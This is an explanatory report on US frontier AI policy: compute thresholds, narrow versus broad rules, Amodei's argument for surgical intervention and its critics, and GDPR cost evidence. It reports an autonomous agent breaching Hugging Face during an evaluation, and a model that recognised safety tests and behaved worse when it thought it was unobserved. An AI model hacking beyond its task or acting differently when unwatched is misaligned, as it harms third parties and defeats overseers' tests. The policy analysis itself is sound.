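# Narrow or broad government intervention on frontier AI: costs, backlash and compute thresholds

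## What counts as narrow or broad regulation of frontier AI?

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws, executive orders and bills that put duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first such measures date from 2023. By December 2026, three US states had statutes and Congress had several competing bills before it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that governments should intervene as narrowly as the danger allows. Critics answer that narrow rules will miss the danger. Both sides use "narrow" and "broad" loosely, so they can seem to disagree about one thing when they are talking about several.

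### The models, their makers and the harms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples, but a program trained only to read X-rays doesn't qualify, however good it is. Officials need criteria they can check, so legislators define the term in two steps. California's SB 53 (reproduced in *California SB 53*, 2025, from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws) first defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It then defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same two steps. Both definitions use the amount of computation as a proxy for capability instead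 of specifying what the model can do.

Very few companies build frontier models, because training them is so expensive. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Of the companies it would have bound, Google, Meta and OpenAI fought it and Anthropic gave it measured support, according to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Many more organizations work with these models, including startups that build products on them, universities that study them, and firms that fine-tune them (train them further on their own data). Much of the dispute over any given bill is about whether it would also regulate these organizations.

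The harms in question are called "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user, known as "loss of control". The definition excludes risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the bill behind that state's law, uses the same casualty and damage figures, as does the FRONTIER Act. None of these definitions covers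 a biased hiring tool or a faked video.

Some of the listed conduct has already happened on a smaller scale. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, during an internal evaluation. That kind of cyberattack is on the statutory list, but it would meet the statutes' description of a catastrophe only if the damage reached the figures above.

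### Training compute and the threshold

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Computers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far off its answers are, and adjust the weights slightly. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, each of which is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. FLOP is often confused with FLOPS, which stands for operations per second and measures speed.

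Most of the American laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach it. Developers reach it in months by running many thousands of chips at once. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

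A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It is comparable to engine size in motorcycle licensing, which legislators use as a rough proxy for dangerous riding, accepting that some harmless riders will need the license and some dangerous ones will not. Compute thresholds are appealing because a developer can usually work out before training whether its next model will exceed them.

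### Four meanings of "broad"

Regulation of frontier AI can be called broad in at least four different senses. When Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, her state's frontier AI law, in December 2025, she wrote in an attached memorandum that the bill as drafted "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She was objecting to the duties the bill imposed. The bill was aimed at large-scale models and was not broad in the number of companies it covered.

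The simplest measure of a rule's breadth is how many actors it binds. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act is close to the narrow end. It covers only developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. Colorado's legislation on algorithmic discrimination is near the broad end. As Kohler described it in 2024, it required both developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to prevent such discrimination. A deployer is an organization that puts a system to use, so the legislation can cover a company with no AI researchers.

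Rules also differ in how much they demand. SB 53 demands little of a frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less. When such a company releases a model, it must publish a report that gives a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, demands far more. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A rule's length is a poor guide to how much it demands, since a one-line prohibition can restrict a developer more than a long list of required disclosures.

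Rules also differ in whether they apply before or after harm occurs. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill that Crowell & Moring also describe, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers. A company whose agents never hack anyone would owe nothing under it, although liability has some effect in advance because firms that expect lawsuits take precautions. By contrast, the American AI Security Act, a November 2026 bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline.

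A suspension power in the FRONTIER Act falls between those two ends. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The government could then act before any harm occurred, but only after an official had identified a specific danger. People who want government to wait often mean that it should wait for evidence, which is a much weaker condition than waiting for a disaster.

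The last meaning of narrow or broad is how hard the rule is to undo. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, circulated an earlier draft that would have displaced state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A provision like that lapses without anyone having to repeal it. The coverage thresholds in the FRONTIER Act itself are much harder to change, but only downward. The Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of AI security must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, and may raise them by regulation, which would release some developers from the duties. Lowering them below the figures in the Act to cover more developers would take a new act of Congress, so a rule's narrowness can also be hard to undo.

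Ordinary statutes fall somewhere in the middle. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one. But Hochul and the legislature had already agreed on changes when she signed the first version, so this is weak evidence about how easily anyone could reverse a law that still had determined defenders.

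### Few companies, heavy duties

Rules are often narrow on one of these scales and broad on another. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would cover a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year. Few systems could meet both tests. Yet Broadband Breakfast reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order the operator of such a system to slow it or shut it down, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would likewise apply only to developers above a compute threshold, but it would require them to submit their models to government testing before putting them on the market, according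 to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Utah, by contrast, requires generative AI systems to disclose to consumers that they are synthetic. This rule, which Kohler mentions, covers ordinary consumer services and imposes very little on each.

Politicians who call a bill "targeted" usually mean that it covers few companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin praised the FRONTIER Act for "focusing only on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. That is a fair description of whom the bill covers, but it would require large developers to register with the government and pay for an annual audit, and would put the very largest under continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

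Regulation that binds only a few companies can still have a large effect on others, because so many businesses depend on what those companies make. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to SB 1047's requirement of a shutdown capability because she expected other developers to avoid building on a model that someone might switch off. The bill was vetoed, so her prediction was never tested. In a note to clients, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the law firm Shumaker describes a milder effect. It expects the Illinois duties, which fall on a narrow set of very large developers, to change vendor contracts and purchasing checks at ordinary companies.

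### Rules on building a model and rules on using one

Suppose a hospital uses a model to help sort patients, a bank uses the same model to assess loan applications, and an employer uses it to rank job candidates. A rule on development applies to the company that made the model, however these customers use it, while a rule on use applies to the hospital, the bank or the employer, and its requirements depend on the kind of decision being made.

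Most state AI laws are closer to rules on use. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with the usual state concerns of bias, discrimination and consumer deception, and an analysis in the National Law Review lists Colorado's duties on deployers and Illinois's laws on biometrics and AI in employment. SB 1047 would have imposed its main duties before training and before release. Developers who opposed it said government should regulate harmful uses instead. Governor Gavin Newsom leaned the same way in his veto, writing that the bill took no account of whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also objected, in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense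 of security. His objections that the bill covered too few models and asked too much of those it covered are compatible, because how many models a law covers is separate from how much it requires of them.

Rules on use suit discrimination well, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee how every employer will rank candidates with it, and the employer can at least check its own results. They suit the catastrophic harms less well. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test at OpenAI, with a model that the company had not released, so there was no customer whose use a law could have governed. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover such a case,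 because it applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast asks whether it would cover the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill was introduced.

Development rules for frontier models tend to bind far fewer actors than use rules do, but that is because of the scope legislators have chosen. A development rule with a low enough compute threshold would cover university laboratories, and a use rule could cover only a single medical procedure. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule, with duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

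### Chronology

- **October 30, 2023:** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties above 10^26 operations; President Donald Trump revokes it on January 20, 2025.
- **August 1, 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force, with its duties phased in over several years.
- **September 29, 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047, which both houses of California's legislature had passed.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.
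- **December 19, 2025:** Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act; the amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- **July 6, 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*; it takes effect on January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
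- **July 23, 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the federal FRONTIER Act; by December 1 Trahan was reworking it without Obernolte's agreement to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

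## What is the argument for intervening as narrowly as possible?

The best-known case for narrow rules comes from someone who thinks the danger is severe. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that AI systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields might be only one or two years away, and that AI could come to walk an amateur through building a biological weapon or slip out of human control. He nevertheless told governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". The essay is 38 pages long, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and this advice takes up one paragraph near the start, with scattered remarks and footnotes after it. Put together, they make an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

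1. A voluntary precaution mostly costs the company that takes it. A law can destroy economic value and coerces companies that doubt the risk, and there is some chance that the doubters are right.
2. Regulations often backfire or worsen the problem they address, and this happens more when the technology is changing fast.
3. When campaigners demand extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, they provoke a backlash, after which even modest rules are hard to pass.
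4. As of January 2026, nobody had strong enough evidence of imminent, concrete danger to justify much heavier rules, or knew enough about the danger to write rules that would have a chance of working.
5. Limited rules can produce some of that evidence cheaply, by making developers disclose what they find.
6. Governments should therefore start with limited rules, and strengthen them if the evidence warrants it.

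Amodei wants intervention to be narrow, but he still thinks laws are necessary, because precautions cost money and companies compete. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, they account for close to 5% of the cost of running the model. A competitor can save that money by switching off its own classifiers, which gives every other company a reason to do the same. Amodei thinks a credible risk is reason enough for a company to spend its own money on precautions, but he wants better evidence before a government imposes costs on others.

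The limited rules he has in mind are transparency rules, which require developers to publish their safety plans, test results and incidents but don't prescribe how safe a model must be. He gives SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples and praises them for sparing smaller companies. (He writes in a footnote that neither law applies to companies with under $500 million in revenue, but SB 53 still requires a basic report from them.) In January he also thought it might soon be time for a targeted law on biological weapons, because developers were learning which safeguards a government could reasonably require. The evidence can therefore be strong enough to justify a law on one danger before it is strong enough for others. He adds that the evidence must be gathered honestly, so that it could also show a lack of danger.

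### Why Amodei expects rules to go wrong

Amodei uses the phrase "safety theater" for tests and rules that waste a lot of time without making anyone safer. He worries that a law full of such tests would both waste time and add to the backlash by making safety legislation in general look silly.

Amodei's evidence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy under which the company applies stronger safeguards once a model reaches defined levels of capability. In a footnote he writes that Anthropic has repeatedly found it easy to make the policy too rigid, by drawing lines that seemed important beforehand and looked silly afterwards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were never on the list. He gives no breakdown of the 95%, so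 it is best read as emphasis. His observation still deserves some weight, because Anthropic knew the technology well and could rewrite its policy when it got something wrong, and legislators usually have neither advantage.

I'd be careful about how far this goes, though.

Outsiders cannot easily check a company's account of its own internal rules, and the experience it describes supports flexible rules at least as well as light ones. A rule can be flexible and still very demanding. For example, a legislature could require developers to satisfy an inspector that the chance of a catastrophe is low, and leave the method entirely to them.

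Amodei's example of a good rule is export controls on advanced chips, which he calls simple and says "appear to mostly just work". He offers no evidence for this in the footnote, although in June he credited the controls with a major part in America's lead over China in AI. Export controls cost chipmakers revenue by blocking sales they want to make, so they aren't a light intervention. He favors them because an official can apply them without judging whether any particular model is dangerous. He therefore uses "surgical" to mean simple and well aimed, and he will accept a considerable burden on companies when he thinks the danger is clear.

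### The 2024 version

Anthropic had made much of this argument fifteen months earlier. In *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, it asked for rules "as surgical as possible". It wanted any law to make developers publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way of verifying them. The law should also give developers a reason to adopt good policies, since a company could satisfy a pure disclosure rule by announcing very weak ones. Finally, the law should be simple and free of burdens unrelated to catastrophic risk. Anthropic also made an early version of the point about backlash, writing that one of the worst things that could happen to the cause of preventing catastrophic risk was for people to associate necessary regulation with burdensome or illogical rules.

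The company also rejected regulating only particular uses. It argued that a chatbot can be used for almost any purpose, and that the underlying model is the easiest thing to track because building it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

Anthropic's 2024 text argued for restraint, but it also urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could lead to knee-jerk rules that would hamper progress and still fail to prevent harm. By the time the eighteen months ran out in April 2026, California and New York had enacted transparency laws, but Congress had passed no equivalent. Anthropic had asked for more than disclosure in 2024. In January 2026 Amodei recommended starting with disclosure and leaving most of the rest until the evidence improved, even though he thought the danger was much closer by then.

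### An invented example

An example with invented numbers helps show which premises matter most. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. A narrow rule costs 1 unit and averts 10% of the harm, and a broad rule costs 15 units and averts 50%. If *p* is the chance of the catastrophe without any rule, the narrow rule has an expected net benefit of 100*p* − 1 and the broad rule 500*p* − 15.

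| Chance of catastrophe | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +1 | −5 |
| 3.5% | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 10% | +9 | +35 |

If the chance is below 1%, neither rule is worth having. The narrow rule is better between 1% and 3.5%, and the broad rule is better above 3.5%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% therefore can't justify the narrow rule on costs and benefits alone, and has to appeal to politics or the value of waiting.

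The first argument for a narrow rule is political, since a broad bill may fail. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the narrow rule is sure to pass, and a failed broad bill leaves nothing. The narrow rule is worth 9 and the broad bill is worth 35 if it survives, so the broad bill is the better bet only if its chance of surviving exceeds 9/35, or about 26%. Even if catastrophe were certain, the broad bill would still need a chance of about 20%.

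This argument depends heavily on the assumption that if a broad bill fails, no law will follow. Exactly a year after SB 1047 failed, California passed a narrower law, which Anthropic (2025) endorsed after considering what it called the lessons of the earlier attempt. If a narrow law is likely to follow anyway, the main drawback of trying for a broad one is the delay.

The value of waiting depends on what legislators learn and how fast they act on it. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. Adopting the broad rule immediately is worth 15 on average. Starting with the narrow rule and switching to the broad one if the chance turns out to be 10% is worth 18 if legislators always switch in time, and 5 if they never do. Starting narrow is better only if legislators would switch in time in more than about 77% of cases.

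Even that overstates the case for the narrow rule, because it assumes that nobody could relax the broad rule after learning that the chance was only 2%. If legislators could cut back a broad rule as easily as they could expand a narrow one, starting narrow would save only the broad rule's extra cost in the meantime.

### Will the evidence come in time?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is the most thorough of Amodei's critics on this point. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he agrees that surgical intervention is almost always wise, "provided you still do enough to get the job done". But he worries that the first clear evidence of danger may be the harm itself. Each month without a biological attack makes people more relaxed, and they learn that a model was too helpful to attackers only after someone has used it in an attack. He also expects the damage from such attacks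 to follow a power law, with a few events accounting for most of the total, so the first successful attack could be enormous. By then it would be too late to withdraw a model whose weights anyone could download.

Some of the best support for this objection comes from Amodei himself, who writes that the training process probably contains many traps, some of which may become evident only when it is too late. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of its safety tests as tests. When its researchers altered a model's internal state so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A transparency rule makes a company publish its test results, but those results will be falsely reassuring if the model behaves well during a test only because it has recognized it as a test.

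Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic's position was that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. In 2026 Amodei argued that stronger government action should wait for stronger evidence of danger. Amodei can partly answer the charge, because the earlier statement reads as a rule for Anthropic's own conduct and the later one concerns what a government may force on everybody. But that distinction doesn't protect people from a less careful company, and Amodei himself says that the least responsible companies lobby hardest against regulation.

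The best reply to Mowshowitz is that the evidence did arrive before a catastrophe, and Amodei, the leading advocate of starting small, did ask for more intervention when it came. In June 2026, less than five months after the January essay, he wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and that it was time to go beyond transparency. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he thought could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He now wanted mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Government would be able to block a model that failed.

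That supports the argument, but it comes from the most favorable case. Software attacks are common and range widely in size, so people can learn a lot from them before a disaster. Amodei had said in January that they were also much less likely than biological attacks to kill people. An engineered pandemic or an escaped model might come with no such warning. Amodei's evidence also came from a model that his own company had built and tested, and he did not credit any disclosure law with revealing the danger.

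### Laws take longer than models

Timely evidence doesn't help if the law comes too late. Amodei acknowledged this problem in June, when he wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to outclassing human experts. State law is faster, but still too slow. The RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after Hochul signed it. In January 2026, Amodei described Claude Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's most recent model, and by August *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) was reporting test scores for Claude Opus 5. Federal legislation was still largely stalled at the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), although Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January.

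Amodei could answer that because legislatures are slow, it is better to propose a narrow bill they will pass than a broad one that might die in committee. That is a fair defense of the first, limited law, but his argument also depends on passing a stronger law later, under greater time pressure.

A better answer is to write the stronger duties now and have them apply only once a model shows a dangerous capability. Anthropic's own scaling policy works this way, and in 2024 the company called such policies a prototype for regulation. Developers whose models never showed such a capability would bear little of the cost. But legislators would have to describe the danger in advance, and Amodei had said they did not yet know enough to do that. Someone would also have to decide that a model had the capability, even if its developer denied it. Mowshowitz complains that the January essay contains nothing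 about building the capacity to slow development if that became necessary. By June, Amodei was at least calling for foundations that would let governments respond more quickly.

### Who gains from restraint?

Amodei runs a company that the rules would bind. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, approves of most of the January essay but still advises some skepticism. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), he notes that Amodei has "significant skin in the game" as Anthropic's value climbs, and that this may influence his analysis. A light disclosure rule suits a company that already publishes long safety reports, because it costs that company little and obliges its competitors to disclose more.

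Others make the opposite accusation. David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, says that Anthropic is pursuing "regulatory capture" by using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. When Amodei called for binding regulation in June, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted more accusations of this kind. It is hard to see both light rules and heavy rules as proof of the same self-interest. According to Kahn, Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller competitors, through exemptions based on revenue or training costs. Frazier notes that startups dispute how much such exemptions spare them.

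A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but it matters for claims that readers have to take on trust, such as how often Anthropic's own rules misfired. It matters most for predictions of backlash, because a company that warns that a bill will provoke opposition can add to that opposition. Mowshowitz thinks this has happened, and that Anthropic used the case for surgical rules against bills that were already surgical, including SB 1047. The record is more mixed. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in an August letter that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. By then the legislature had adopted many of the amendments Anthropic wanted, so the company had both weakened the bill and given it qualified support.

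Mowshowitz also disputes Amodei's account of where the backlash came from. Amodei blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 who called for extreme action, while Mowshowitz mainly blames a coordinated campaign by powerful economic interests, helped by time passing without anything terrible happening. If he is right, moderation will reduce opposition less than Amodei thinks, because companies that stand to lose money will fight a modest rule too. Mowshowitz does concede some overreach. He thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and that several proposals set their compute thresholds too low.

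### People who want less

Sacks objects to any dedicated regulator, which he calls "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. He predicts long queues of models waiting for approval and an advantage for China, which he says would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that some of China's AI laws, such as those on labeling AI-generated content, are already stricter than America's. The restaurant example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less helpful on queues, since a restaurant doesn't need a new inspection for every dish.

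Frazier's position is closer to Amodei's, but he puts more emphasis on what government should leave alone. He wants "permissionless innovation" for what he calls Boring AI, meaning everything short of the very powerful systems Amodei describes, and would reserve intervention for proven risks at the frontier. He also wants sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. He offers them as a restraint on regulators, but they also weaken the case for starting narrow, because a broad rule is much easier to undo if it expires by itself.

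Another option is to rely on existing law. Hacking and murder are already crimes, and victims can already sue a careless company. This adds no new costs and avoids having to predict how AI will develop. It works reasonably well when the harm is small enough to compensate and a court can reach the culprit, but badly for a pandemic, where the damages could exceed what any company could pay.

The case for general resilience is stronger. Better disease surveillance, vaccines and computer security would help against an attack whatever model the attacker used, including a foreign one beyond the reach of American rules. Some cheap measures are still missing. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, and he supports compulsory screening of such orders. But he doubts that defense alone can be enough in biology, because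 a pathogen spreads by itself while vaccination requires organizing millions of people. Anthropic (2026) also warns in its Advanced AI Framework that the most important of these defenses take years to build, which is a reason to begin early whatever one thinks about regulating developers.

### People who want much more

The best-developed stricter alternative is something like a license, where a developer must satisfy an outside body before releasing a model. Amodei has held a version of this view since June, when he published an essay comparing frontier models to airplanes. He had given up on light duties, but he still wanted the rules to cover few companies and give officials little discretion. The framework Anthropic published with the essay would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion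 a year on research. It also suggests limiting the regulator to a list of specific violations, or requiring it to go to court for any penalty.

Others would give government more power. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers of covered frontier models to give the National Security Agency access to them, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, accepts that approved private firms might eventually do the checking, but insists that government must always be able to act when those firms fail. The argument for this kind of regime is that it stops a dangerous model before release, but it depends on tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and those tests are still immature.

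Supporters of a halt think testing is not enough. Casar, who introduced the bill with Sanders to ban superintelligence, says that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Supporters of a halt would reject the invented figure of 1,000 above as far too low, because even a small probability of human extinction can justify a very expensive rule, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Amodei, who had called in September for slower development, answered in a November 2026 proposal that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He thinks authoritarian states would keep developing AI, and that its benefits are too great to give up if people can build it safely.

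Amodei's support for export controls gives reason to question his claim that a halt is infeasible. In January he wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that someone else would always follow it, but he supports the controls because the recipe needs advanced chips, which democratic countries can withhold. He expects the controls to delay China by a few years at most, after which it would make its own chips. A longer halt would need China's agreement and a way to check that both sides were complying, and Amodei sees no way to get either.

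## What do broad AI rules cost, and who pays?

Amodei's case for narrow rules starts from the claim that a law can destroy economic value. The most visible loss is the work of complying, which includes reading the rules, running tests, writing documents and hiring auditors. A law can also delay a product, costing the company sales and leaving customers without it. Some products never appear because a founder or investor decides the venture would no longer be profitable, as opponents of SB 1047 predicted for open models. And legislators can aim a rule at the wrong thing, which produces what Amodei calls safety theater.

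Compliance work is the easiest of these costs to measure, because companies know roughly how many hours their staff spend on it, but it may also be the smallest. Companies that were never founded don't appear in any records, so economists have to infer the loss by comparing places or periods with and without a rule.

### Fixed costs and small firms

A lot of compliance work costs about the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose a rule requires $300,000 of legal and technical work a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $3 billion. For a startup that takes in $3 million, it is 10%, which could be its entire profit. The large company may even end up better off if the rule drives away competitors that would have taken some of its customers.

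The same arithmetic applies to products that don't exist yet. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) models a developer who builds an app only if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of making it. As an invented example, suppose an app costs $20,000 to build and should bring in $22,000. If a rule adds $3,000 to the cost and takes $1,000 off the revenue, the developer expects to lose $2,000 and doesn't build it. Developers don't know in advance which apps will succeed, so some of the apps they give up on would have been hits. If they did know, the rule would remove only apps that were barely worth building, and the loss would be small.

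### What happened after the GDPR

The nearest thing to a large experiment with broad rules is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, requires firms to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using it, and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater. It applies so broadly that Johnson (2023), in the literature review *Economic research on privacy regulation*, notes that one can think of it as a "law of the whole economy".

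The best-known result concerns venture capital, the money investors put into young companies. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) uses records of investment deals from January 2014 to April 2019. It compares the change in Europe after the law with the change in the United States over the same period, assuming that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. European ventures got 26.1% fewer deals a month than if they had followed the US trend, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The drop was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. It was largest in the first six months, and some of it persisted for another six.

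The worst losses were among young and data-heavy firms, as one would expect if the law was the cause. The size of the effect is less certain. Johnson points out that capital moves freely between countries, so the law could affect investment in America too. If an investor moved a deal from Berlin to Boston, the method would count it twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

Later work suggests that the investors who pulled back were mainly American. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a working paper, found that European deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to American ventures. Deals by European investors fell by about 13%, but that result was not statistically significant. Two of the paper's authors had support from Data Catalyst. A revised version (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), which also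 compared industries more and less exposed to the law, put the relative decline at 19.2% for financing rounds with American investors and no European ones. The earlier version attributes the difference between American and European investors to uncertainty about which practices the courts would accept, which was harder to resolve from abroad.

The most dramatic figures come from Janßen and colleagues, who followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the entry rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the decline was not limited to apps that few people would have used. The researchers estimate that the lower entry rate would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

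The GDPR probably did not cause all of this. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was carrying out its first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. More than a month before the law took effect, the number of apps in Google's store fell by 116,654 in a single day. Apple, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, a similar rate to before. The study had no control group that could separate the effect of Google's decisions from that of the law.

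Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, and Google's purge doesn't account for their answers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who stayed in business, so it misses any the law drove out. The GDPR probably eliminated many apps, but the survey is not evidence that it eliminated a third of them.

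*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites cut their use of these suppliers for EU visitors by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinized most.

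Established companies seem to have suffered much less than startups. Johnson describes a study of nearly 267,000 European and American firms that found no significant effect on profit margins overall, but a 1.9% reduction in data-intensive sectors. This fits the fixed-cost argument fairly well.

### How much of this carries over to AI

The GDPR is most useful as evidence about AI rules that resemble it. Like the GDPR, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses and Colorado's legislation on discrimination apply to many ordinary businesses and leave them to work out what compliance means. SB 53 is less similar because it puts its main duties on a few very large developers, none of which depends on early-stage investment.

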